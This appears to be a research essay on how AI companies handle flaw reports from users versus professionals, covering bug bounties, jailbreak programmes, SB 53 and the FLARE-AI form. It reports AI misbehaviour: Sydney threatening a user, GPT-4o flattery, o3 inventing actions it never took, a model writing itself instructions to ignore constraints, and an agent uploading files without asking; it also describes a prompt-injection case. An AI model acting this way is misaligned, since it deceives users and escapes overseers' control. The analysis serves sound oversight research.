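Some indirect evidence suggests that the public mostly encounters flaws that companies exclude. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection of harms and failures involving AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents, but only about 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports about these. The database depends heavily on press coverage, so it probably overstates how common newsworthy harms are. It also records incidents rather than the reports that companies receive, and nobody appears to have published a breakdown of those reports by type of sender.

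An auditor could remove the effect of scope by comparing users and professionals who reported the same type of flaw, but the type depends partly on how the reporter describes the flaw. For example, a shopping assistant might read a seller's page containing hidden instructions, then tell a customer to email their card number. The customer complains that the chatbot gave dangerous advice, which counts as harmful output. A professional searches the page, finds the hidden text and reports a prompt injection. Both reports concern the same failure, but companies accept reports of prompt injection far more often than reports of harmful output.

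The professional's report is also better, because it identifies the cause. A triager who accepts it and closes the customer's complaint isn't necessarily biased. But if only the customer's complaint arrives, the company will miss a security flaw it would have wanted to fix. Asking the customer which page the assistant had read might be enough to prevent this.

Piao and colleagues found eight companies, including OpenAI, Cohere and GitHub, that excluded AI flaws from their bounties but accepted unpaid reports of them through a form, an email address or a button inside the product. They could not tell which department reads these reports. They suggest that security engineers might handle the paid reports and data scientists the rest. If so, where a reporter sends a report could determine whether it reaches someone able to fix the flaw.

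### OpenAI's three paid programmes

OpenAI's policy has changed since Kuszmar tried to report Time Bandit. In its bounty rules of July 2024, OpenAI excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations, explaining that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". People could report them through a separate form, without payment. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had three programmes that paid for reports.

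| Programme | Who may enter | Secrecy | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | The public, through Bugcrowd | In the 2024 rules, until OpenAI allowed publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days | $100,000 before bonuses |
| Safety Bug Bounty | The public, through Bugcrowd | The security programme's rules, with additions | $7,500 |
| Bio Bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI selects | A non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |

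OpenAI (2026) opened the Safety Bug Bounty in March for harmful behaviour that doesn't qualify as a security vulnerability. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, and ways around bans and other account controls. SecurityWeek reported that it follows the rules of OpenAI's security programme, with several additions. The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them.

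Anyone can enter, but some of the conditions are easier for experienced people to meet. A prompt injection that hijacks somebody's agent must work at least half the time. If an attack works 60 per cent of the time, a reporter who tries it ten times has a 17 per cent chance of seeing fewer than five successes, and might give up on a flaw that qualifies. With 50 attempts, the chance of falling below half drops to about 6 per cent. A professional is more likely to know that 50 attempts are worth making, and to have the software to make them. A customer who saw the attack once, on a page that has since changed, can't meet the condition.

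The rule is justified because engineers need to see a failure repeatedly to know whether they have fixed it. But it excludes rare failures, which matter when many people use a product. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed about 10,000 times in a million attempts.

### Paying selected people for jailbreaks

OpenAI pays for one kind of jailbreak, the *universal jailbreak*, through a programme that people must apply to join. A universal jailbreak is a single prompt that gets a model to answer every question in a set, here biology questions that OpenAI's safeguards should block. In July 2026 OpenAI turned a series of temporary campaigns into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

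In earlier rounds, a tester's standing could help them before testing began. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the company would invite "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and also review new applications. It accepted people in groups, and $25,000 was to go to the first person whose prompt cleared all five questions, so an applicant accepted in a later group could start after someone else had won the money. The first version, in July 2025, had a similar arrangement with ten questions, and OpenAI asked applicants for their affiliation and a brief track record.

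OpenAI doesn't publish how much weight it gives to affiliation, or how many unaffiliated applicants it accepts. Asking about affiliation can help it tell researchers from people who want the dangerous answers, so the question isn't proof of favouritism. But applicants with no affiliation or previous findings can give only their name on the form.

A reporter's reputation should matter much less once testing starts, because the test is whether a prompt gets answers to all the questions, which OpenAI set in advance. OpenAI has more discretion over the smaller awards for partial success.

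A tester selected for OpenAI's private programme could earn $50,000 for a universal jailbreak for biology. A student who found the same prompt without having applied could not claim a reward from the Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes such jailbreaks. The student could still apply to the private programme, which accepts applications continuously, but OpenAI might turn them down. A rejected student would have the same options as Kuszmar, which were an unpaid route to the company or an outside body such as CERT/CC.

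Under the April 2026 terms, selected testers had to accept a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications with OpenAI. Testers bound by it can't tell anyone whether OpenAI fixed the flaw. They also can't set a publication date, a step that probably helped to get a response to Time Bandit. There are good reasons to keep working methods of misuse secret, but the agreement also prevents outsiders from learning whether OpenAI treats well-known and unknown testers alike.

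Anthropic has also restricted a bounty for universal jailbreaks to invited testers, but it is more open to reports in general. Piao and colleagues quote it as saying that it will "actively seek any reports on model safety concerns". They count it among nine "active supporters", companies that encourage reports about AI flaws and explain which ones qualify. Google, Microsoft and Meta are also on the list. Even the companies on this list exclude some AI flaws.

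### Open contests

A contest can pay for jailbreaks without selecting people first. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs an arena with open contests in which people try to break AI models, and it pays them by result. If the organiser defines success beforehand and tests every entry the same way, a student's prompt has the same chance as a professor's. A student who does well also gains a record that could help them apply to a private programme later.

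Contests are less useful to people who come across a flaw by accident. The organiser chooses the models and the behaviour that entrants must produce, so a customer misled by a chatbot about cancelling a subscription may find no contest to enter. Contests can also delay reports. Someone who finds a jailbreak in March might save it for a contest in October, whereas a permanent bounty rewards reporting it at once.

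Winning a contest prize proves only that an attack worked. The model's developer still has to decide whether to retrain the model or add a filter. To measure repairs, the organisers could run the winning prompts again three months later and publish how many still worked. Because both veterans and newcomers entered, the organisers could also check whether the developer had fixed the veterans' findings more often.

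### What OpenAI's loyalty tiers are worth

In early November 2026, OpenAI changed its rewards for reporting security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 before bonuses for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. It also pays bonuses for good reports and for flaws in new features, and its five-tier loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to reporters in higher tiers.

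Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a worked example of the highest payment. The reporter finds an exceptional flaw worth $100,000, multiplied by 1.30 because the feature is new and by 1.15 because the report is very good. The reporter is also in the top loyalty tier, called "31337", a hackers' spelling of "elite". The total is $171,925. Dividing by the other factors gives the value of the top tier:

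171,925 ÷ (100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15) = 1.15

The top tier therefore adds 15 per cent. If a newcomer gets no loyalty bonus, the same flaw would earn the two reporters these amounts:

| Flaw and other bonuses | Newcomer | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, $30,000 base, no other bonus | $30,000 | $34,500 |
| Critical, new feature and very good report | $44,850 | $51,578 |
| Exceptional, $100,000 base, no other bonus | $100,000 | $115,000 |
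| Exceptional, new feature and very good report | $149,500 | $171,925 |

The gap between rewards for OpenAI's lowest and top tiers narrows if the lowest tier already carries a bonus. Either way, it is small compared with the gap between GitHub's public and VIP rewards. For flaws in old features, a newcomer to OpenAI's programme who writes a very good report earns the same as a top-tier hunter who writes an ordinary one. Finding a flaw in a new feature adds twice as much to the reward as being in the top tier.

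The loyalty bonus means that equal reports can earn different rewards, but OpenAI is open about this, and the bonus doesn't affect whether it believes a report. Punto Informatico describes the bonus as a reward for people who have taken part for longer. Neither account of the changes mentions faster triage for the higher tiers.

Any hidden advantage for well-known hunters would more likely lie in the base reward, which OpenAI chooses from a range. If a reviewer could reasonably value a critical flaw at either $20,000 or $30,000, choosing the higher figure for a well-known hunter would raise the payment by 50 per cent, more than three times the effect of the top loyalty tier. An auditor could not detect this from the published bonuses and would have to compare the base rewards for similar flaws.

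The increase may also change who reports to OpenAI. Punto Informatico notes that OpenAI's rewards had been lower than its competitors', and that it had paid the firm Parameter Labs only $5,000 for a flaw that let people read private chats. Higher rewards could attract more experienced bug hunters, as they did at Google in 2024. Newcomers would then face more competition to report each flaw first. The changes cover only security flaws, so someone who reports a chatbot's flattery would not benefit.

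### Hacktron and OpenAI's internal code

In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, got into OpenAI's internal code through its public help forum. Their own account, by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describes two flaws that they combined:

1. The forum runs on software from another company, Discourse. A faulty image decoder in that software let the researchers take control of the forum by uploading an image.
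2. A flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees who logged in to the forum.

The researchers started examining the forum's image uploads and gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse software. It found that the image decoder lacked some security fixes. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code. Less than three days after they started on the image uploads, the researchers used Codex to open a harmless pull request, a proposal to change the code, and then stopped.

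| | OpenAI's sign-in flaw | Discourse's image flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 25 July, between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC | 25 July |
| First reply listed | 25 July, 22:49 UTC | 26 July |
| Fixed | By the time of that reply | Fix ready on 27 July, public warning on 28 July |
| Reward | $6,500 on 1 September | None listed |

OpenAI fixed its part within about 14 hours, on a Saturday, whereas Kuszmar spent weeks trying to reach anyone at the company. The strength of the proof probably explains the difference. OpenAI could find in its own code a pull request that no outsider should have been able to open. It didn't have to trust Hacktron or judge whether a chatbot had invented something, which was the difficulty with Uzonyi's report.

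But the researchers also had friends at OpenAI, and messaged them on X that afternoon. They added the pull request to their Bugcrowd report during the same two hours, so their timeline can't separate the effect of the proof from that of the contacts. OpenAI's records could show whether engineers had already started work on the first report that morning, in which case neither the pull request nor the friends would explain why they began.

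OpenAI would probably have hurried to fix this type of flaw whoever reported it. Anyone with this access could have read the company's code, and the same attack worked on ordinary users who logged in to the forum. Jailbreaks seldom threaten an AI developer so directly, and they are harder to fix. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can act within hours on a report made through Bugcrowd, but weak evidence about how it would treat an unknown person who reported a less alarming flaw.

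Hacktron's standing may have mattered more to how OpenAI judged the researchers' conduct. When OpenAI paid them, it said that its bounty explicitly excluded testing the forum and that it was paying only for the flaw on its own side. The researchers had found a way to exploit that flaw by breaking into a system outside the bounty's scope, and had proved it through an employee's account. OpenAI's 2024 rules told testers to use only their own accounts unless they had permission. If that rule still applied, the company overlooked a serious breach of it because the finding was valuable, because the researchers had stopped early and reported at once, or because they were recognisable professionals. A student could also make a valuable finding, stop early and report at once, but would be unwise to count on the same response.

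The payment took much longer than the fix, arriving 38 days after the report. It matched the usual maximum for one flaw that OpenAI had listed in 2024. Under the November rules, a critical flaw in a core product could earn more than four times as much. OpenAI extended the new rates to bounties from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron had missed that window by about a month.

OpenAI also announced in November that another firm, Cathedral Systems, would test its defences. In *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*, OpenAI says Cathedral's researchers will work alongside its own teams and use its models. They will have permission and colleagues inside the company before they find a flaw, whereas Hacktron's researchers had to find one first and then message their friends.

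## Misaligned behaviour reported by users and independent researchers

Someone whose chatbot has flattered, threatened or lied to them usually has only a conversation to show, whereas Hacktron could point OpenAI to a change in OpenAI's own code. Nobody attacked the model, so the person assessing the report has no exploit to test and must decide whether the behaviour was a flaw or merely odd.

### Why these reports are hard to check

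A triager can often test a jailbreak by pasting in the prompt. Misaligned behaviour can be harder to reproduce, because it may depend on an hour of earlier messages or on a version of the model that the company has since replaced. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so a triager who opens a complaint a month late may be testing a different model with the same name.

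Chance also makes one person's complaint weak evidence that a model has changed. Suppose a model used to flatter users in 10 per cent of its answers and now does so in 20 per cent. Someone who reads ten answers has a 62 per cent chance of seeing at least two flattering ones, but would have had a 26 per cent chance with the old model. Across 10,000 answers, the number of flattering ones would rise from about 1,000 to about 2,000, an increase too large to be explained by chance.

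Companies also have no agreed scale for how serious such behaviour is. Until the spring of 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. A company will struggle to rate an outsider's report of deception if it hasn't decided how much deception should stop its own release.

The evidence is often a screenshot, which is easy to fake, or a private conversation that the user would rather not share. This leaves more room for status to matter than in the earlier example of the veteran and the newcomer, where steps that anyone could follow almost erased the difference between them.

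### Bing: from a support forum to the front page

On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft was testing in India for its search engine, Bing. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the replies that Gupta posted. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it answered, "No one will listen to you or believe you." The complaint received little attention for the next three months. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that another user had asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, and that a support agent had asked whether this was "a Bing issue".

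| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2022 | Gupta posts Sydney's replies |
| 5 December 2022 | A further post in the thread shows similar behaviour |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft releases the new Bing to a wider audience |
| 14 February | News sites cover strange replies that users have shared on Reddit |
| 15 February | Microsoft acknowledges that long chats can go wrong |
| 16 February | *The New York Times* publishes columnist Kevin Roose's account of a chat in which Bing declared its love for him |
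| 17 February | Microsoft limits chats to five exchanges per session and 50 per day |
| 20 February | Ben Schmidt, who works at the data-mapping firm Nomic, draws attention to Gupta's thread |

The limit came 86 days after Gupta's post but only ten days after the wider release. On 19 February Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney ran for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. If his first statement was sincere, the complaints never reached the people who could act on them, so those people can't have dismissed Gupta for being unknown.

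Gupta's evidence was also weaker in some respects. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta swore at the bot and threatened it, which might have led a triager to blame Gupta. But provocation didn't disqualify later reports. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) describes researchers and journalists who had got Bing to become "emotional". By then, many people were using the same product, so one person's screenshot supported another's.

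Roose's position clearly got him access. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that theirs was exactly the sort of conversation the company needed to have. Whether his column led to the fix is less clear. Fortune (2023) had already covered users' screenshots on 14 February, including one in which Bing insisted that a film due in December 2022 was still in the future. The next day, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could lead to answers outside its "designed tone", and that it might add a tool for starting afresh.

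Microsoft imposed the limit two days later. Roose's column appeared in between, but the programmer Simon Willison had also collected users' examples in a post. Willison (2023) recalls in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* that the post soon drew more than a million visitors. The limit could have resulted from Roose's standing as a columnist, the wider publicity or Microsoft's existing plans, and the dates don't show which of these mattered.

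The limit on chat length avoided the problem but did not fix it. Microsoft had found that only about 1 per cent of conversations ran to 50 or more messages, but users soon asked it to bring back longer chats. Microsoft replied that internal testing would not typically find such long, intricate sessions. Its testers in India had described much the same behaviour in November. Microsoft later took down the forum, and Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, links to an archived copy.

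### GPT-4o: expert testers and anonymous ratings

Before OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it had a warning from people with much higher standing. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't explicitly identify flattery. The model did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with those of users on the old one. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it gave the users' ratings more weight than the experts' concerns.

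User ratings were part of the cause, because the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Feedback buttons are a poor way to report flaws that please users. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so users who received flattery may have clicked thumbs-up and encouraged more of it.

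OpenAI describes the release and withdrawal as follows:

- On Thursday 24 April it began the release, which it completed the next day.
- Over the weekend it monitored early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving.
- Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.
- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

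The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's account mentions both user feedback and "internal signals", so it doesn't establish how much complaints contributed or whether any came from famous people. But the number of complaints alone could have been enough. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. If one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints and wouldn't have needed to trust any one sender.

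The repair was also unusually easy because OpenAI had a better version to restore. Microsoft could not have solved its problem by returning to the version of Sydney that Gupta had used.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for flattery before launches and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user ratings were good. This gives its expert testers more influence than they had in April. OpenAI also planned to let some interested users try certain updates early and comment directly, which could help outsiders notice a problem before an update reaches everyone.

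### What OpenAI did with two research findings

In February 2025 Betley and colleagues, researchers outside OpenAI, reported a result they called emergent misalignment. They further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

OpenAI responded in June with its own study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

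The study also looked for a cause inside the model by comparing its internal activity before and after the harmful training. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into millions of simpler patterns. One pattern, most active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, had a particularly strong effect. Strengthening it made a normal model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the measured misalignment of one misaligned model to zero.

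OpenAI didn't name any released model that it had changed as a result. This isn't necessarily neglect, because the behaviour appeared after someone had trained the model on bad examples, which ordinary ChatGPT users don't do. OpenAI proposed using the pattern as an early warning during training.

The other finding concerned a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that the model often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. In one conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, it often defended them with more fabrications.

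In the introduction to their June study, OpenAI's researchers cited Transluce's report for an example of untruthfulness, but they did not investigate o3's fabrications in the study. OpenAI has since tested newer models for deceptive behaviour, beginning with GPT-5. In March 2026, it added a test for a habit found in GPT-5.1, which used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI says it discovered this habit through its own earlier research, and it isn't clear whether Transluce's report prompted any of these tests.

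Both groups had advantages over Gupta. Transluce had access to o3 before its release and thanked Miles Wang, who became the first author of OpenAI's June study, in its post. A user who noticed the imaginary laptop would probably have had neither advantage. But Betley and colleagues also specified which model to train, which examples to train it on and which questions to ask it, so OpenAI could check the result without trusting them. A student could have published the same instructions, though perhaps fewer people at OpenAI would have read them.

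### Status against volume, publicity and reproducibility

| Report | Volume and publicity | How the company could check it | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta's post, 2022 | A few posts, no press | Its own chat records, if it kept them | A support agent's question |
| Bing, February 2023 | Many users, worldwide press | Long chats with the public product | Limits within ten days of release |
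| GPT-4o's flattery | Complaints from a vast audience | Comparison with the previous version | Withdrawal within days |
| Emergent misalignment | One paper, much discussed by researchers | A training recipe | A detailed study, no named change to a released model |
| o3's invented actions | One research report | Repeated conversations with o3 | A citation, and later tests for deception in newer models |

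The quickest changes to products followed complaints from large numbers of people, most of them unknown, rather than reports from research groups, which suggests that status was not the main influence. The researchers did get attention from OpenAI's scientists. Emergent misalignment received the most thorough examination of the five cases, and it was also the easiest to reproduce by following instructions.

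Gupta's post and the later Bing complaints are the closest comparison, since they concerned similar behaviour by the same company's chatbot. By the time of the later complaints, the product had more users, more press coverage and greater commercial importance, and some of the people complaining had higher status. Status could explain part of the difference in response, but so could any of the other changes. A fairer test would compare two people of different status who each sent Microsoft one transcript through the same form, before the press took an interest.

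These cases are also known because somebody eventually paid attention to them. People would have forgotten Gupta's thread if Bing had behaved well in February, and they have probably forgotten similar complaints about less famous products.

### Companies' own disclosures, and who pays outsiders

The clearest public accounts of misaligned behaviour in 2026 came from companies. No report by a user, student or unaffiliated researcher that year appears to be as well documented publicly. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six cases that it had found during training or evaluation. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, describes an unreleased model that wrote itself instructions to ignore its normal constraints, and an agent that uploaded files to the internet without asking the user.

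Outsiders could not have reported the first case, because they had no access to the model. A customer might well see an agent do something like the second. OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, but an analyst quoted by Chan called the process "internal and voluntary". It is unclear from the announcement whether a customer's report could start an investigation.

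A customer could try OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of potentially harmful actions by the company's agents if the report shows "plausible and material harm". A report that an agent had published someone's tax records would probably qualify, but a report that a chatbot had praised a foolish business plan would have to fit the programme's exception for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. In April 2025 the remedy for flattery was to restore the previous week's model, which a single user could hardly have known.

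Anthropic also invites reports of model safety concerns, but an invitation is not a promise to pay.

From 5 August to 9 September 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit group that studies AI risks, ran a Misalignment Bounty that offered the public rewards for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report that it received 295 submissions and rewarded nine, or 3 per cent. Some of the others may have been genuine, since a contest can turn down a real example for being dull or poorly documented. Palisade published the submissions, so other researchers can check its choices, which they can't do with the reports that companies receive. However, Palisade had no power to change anyone else's model.

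### What California's law offers the public

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives members of the public two places to send a report. When developers of the largest models release a new one, they must publish a way for people to contact them, but the law doesn't require anyone to answer. The state's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports of "critical safety incidents", and its California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where anyone can submit one confidentially.

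Few users will ever see an incident that qualifies. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), limits the term to these events:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
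- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Sydney's insults, GPT-4o's flattery and o3's claims about a laptop it didn't have would all fall outside this list. The last item covers only deceit aimed at the developer, which an outsider could rarely see, so deceiving a customer doesn't count. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which users usually can't check. Yet the state must ask them on its form why the incident qualifies. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments narrowed some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

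Employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents get much more from the law.

| | Member of the public | Employee responsible for these risks |
|---|---|---|
| What they can report | A critical safety incident | A substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law |
| Where | The state's portal or the developer's public contact | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers; at large developers, also an anonymous internal channel |
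| Follow-up | The state "may" review the report | Monthly updates from a large developer on reports made through its internal channel |
| Protection | Confidential submission | A ban on retaliation, with legal fees if they sue and win |

The gap exists partly because employees, unlike ChatGPT users, can lose their jobs for reporting a problem. But the same amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so a contractor who tests a model alongside an employee could see the same danger and have less protection for reporting it.

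SB 53 also ranks reports by sender. The Office of Emergency Services "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The state could defend this as using status as evidence, because developers have the records needed to recognise an incident, and a public form may attract many complaints about rude chatbots. However, outside reports matter most when the developer has missed an incident or kept quiet about it. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but the state can only impose it if it finds out that the incident happened.

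It will be hard to tell how the office uses its discretion. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that the versions sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised yearly totals, but the law only requires these to cover incidents it has reviewed, so they can leave out reports from the public that nobody read. The office could fix this by also publishing how many reports it received from the public and how many of those it read.

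## Reporting forms, anonymity and blind triage

California's form covers only a short list of disasters. FLARE-AI, a website that opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, lets anyone report any flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations.

The 12 systems belong to AI companies, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form requires four answers, while CISA's requires at least 18. Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database.

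The experts included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and three from bounty platforms. Security researchers also tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. The list does not include ordinary users as a group, although the form is meant for them too.

### What the form asks

The student whose play got a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous chemical would go through eight steps:

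- **Step 1** has three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the submission and directs the reporter to the authorities, because even possessing such evidence can be illegal. The student answers no, yes and no.
- **Step 2** covers contact details, which are optional, and the affected system.
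- **Steps 3 to 7** cover the kind of harm, who might suffer it, how serious it is for individuals and for society, how to reproduce the flaw, and whether the reporter plans to publish.
- **Step 8** lets the student download the report and choose who should receive it. The site preselects recipients based on the earlier answers.

Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has about 30.

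The form also has a field for the reporter's country, which some companies need for legal reasons. The sample report describes its sender as an independent observer. Neither detail reveals much about status, but an email address can, as it did in the notices that Çetin and colleagues sent about infected websites.

It is less clear how anonymous a report can be. Contact details are optional, yet the technical appendix lists a "reporter identifier" among the required fields. Both could be true if the identifier were a random code. The appendix also mentions one-way hashing, which turns an identifier into a code that is hard to reverse. If the site hashed an email address without adding a secret, a company that suspected a particular researcher could hash that person's address and check for a match.

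### One report, several recipients

FLARE-AI writes each report in a standard format that software can read and convert for different recipients. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models, the student can fill in one form instead of four. At launch, however, the site delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

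CERT/CC's VINCE is one of the connected systems. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that CERT/CC experts will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The FLARE-AI paper also names MITRE and the model-hosting company Hugging Face as partners in distributing reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't commit them to acting on the reports they receive.

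A route to CERT/CC could have saved David Kuszmar weeks when he tried to report Time Bandit. Knowing whom to contact is one advantage of status, and such a route helps reporters who don't know. It can also create more work, since a report sent to ten organisations may need ten people to read it. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, warns of a flood of minor reports. If recipients respond by ranking senders, as the bounty platforms did, easier reporting could make status matter more.

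### Whether standard fields make status matter less

A good form can prompt a newcomer for details that a veteran would include anyway. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, for example through an app or another company's product. Most existing forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. A student who supplies them gives the triager less reason to rely on the student's track record.

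But the form doesn't make the student more skilled at reporting. The student may leave the optional fields blank, or write that the jailbreak "usually works" where a professional would report 31 successes in 50 attempts. The form might even widen the gap between their reports if the professional fills in all 30 fields and the student fills in only six.

Nobody has published measurements of whether FLARE-AI changes any of this. Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. A trial could randomly assign newcomers and veterans to use either the form or a blank text box, then compare how often triagers accept their reports. Including both groups would show whether the form narrows the gap between them or helps both equally.

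### Why optional anonymity may not help newcomers

Anonymity protects people who fear a lawsuit or losing their account, but a triager may still expect less of a report because it has no name on it.

Suppose veterans send 40 of 100 reports, of which 60 per cent are valid, and newcomers send the other 60, of which 10 per cent are valid. If the company hides every name, a triager should expect 30 per cent of the reports to be valid. If names are optional and all the veterans sign while none of the newcomers do, the triager can infer that every unsigned report is from a newcomer and should expect only 10 per cent of those reports to be valid.

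A company that wants triagers to ignore status therefore has to hide it for every reporter. This is *blind triage*, and the closest evidence about it comes from scientific peer review, in which experts judge papers before publication. The experts can see who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

### The same papers, with and without names

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly divided a computer science conference's reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality, then estimated how much an author's standing changed the odds of a positive score from a reviewer who could see who the author was.

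| At least one author, or the paper, is from this group | Odds of a positive score multiplied by | Chance, starting from 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 21% |
| Top university | 1.58 | 20% |
| Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 25% |

The 14 per cent is the model's estimate for a paper of average quality with none of the characteristics it included. Reviewers who could see names also volunteered to read fewer papers, 19.9 on average against 24.9 for those who could not, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. A triager who chooses which reports to open from a list of names could do the same.

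There is reason to be cautious about the size of these effects. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) showed that this kind of test can have a 50 per cent or higher chance of finding a bias that doesn't exist, even when it is designed to keep that chance below 5 per cent. A poor measure of quality can cause this. The scores two blind reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers and the two scores capture only part of the difference, the rest can look like an effect of fame.

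Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided this problem by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known younger researcher. Huber's team submitted it to a finance journal (*Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*). Each invitation to reviewers named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody.

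*Pandora's Box*, a short account of the experiment, reports that about 3,300 people were invited to review the paper and 821 agreed. People who like an author may be more likely to agree to review, which could distort the verdicts. To prevent this, the second stage used only reviewers whose invitation had not named an author, and randomly gave each of them one of the three versions.

| Author shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection |
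|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 38.5% | 23% |
| Nobody | 30.7% | 48% |
| Inoua, the novice | 28.5% | 65% |

The percentages in the middle column presumably leave out people who never replied, since 821 is a quarter of 3,300. For identical text, showing Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points compared with showing no name, while showing Inoua's raised it by 17. This was one paper with one pair of authors, whose names may also have suggested different nationalities or backgrounds.

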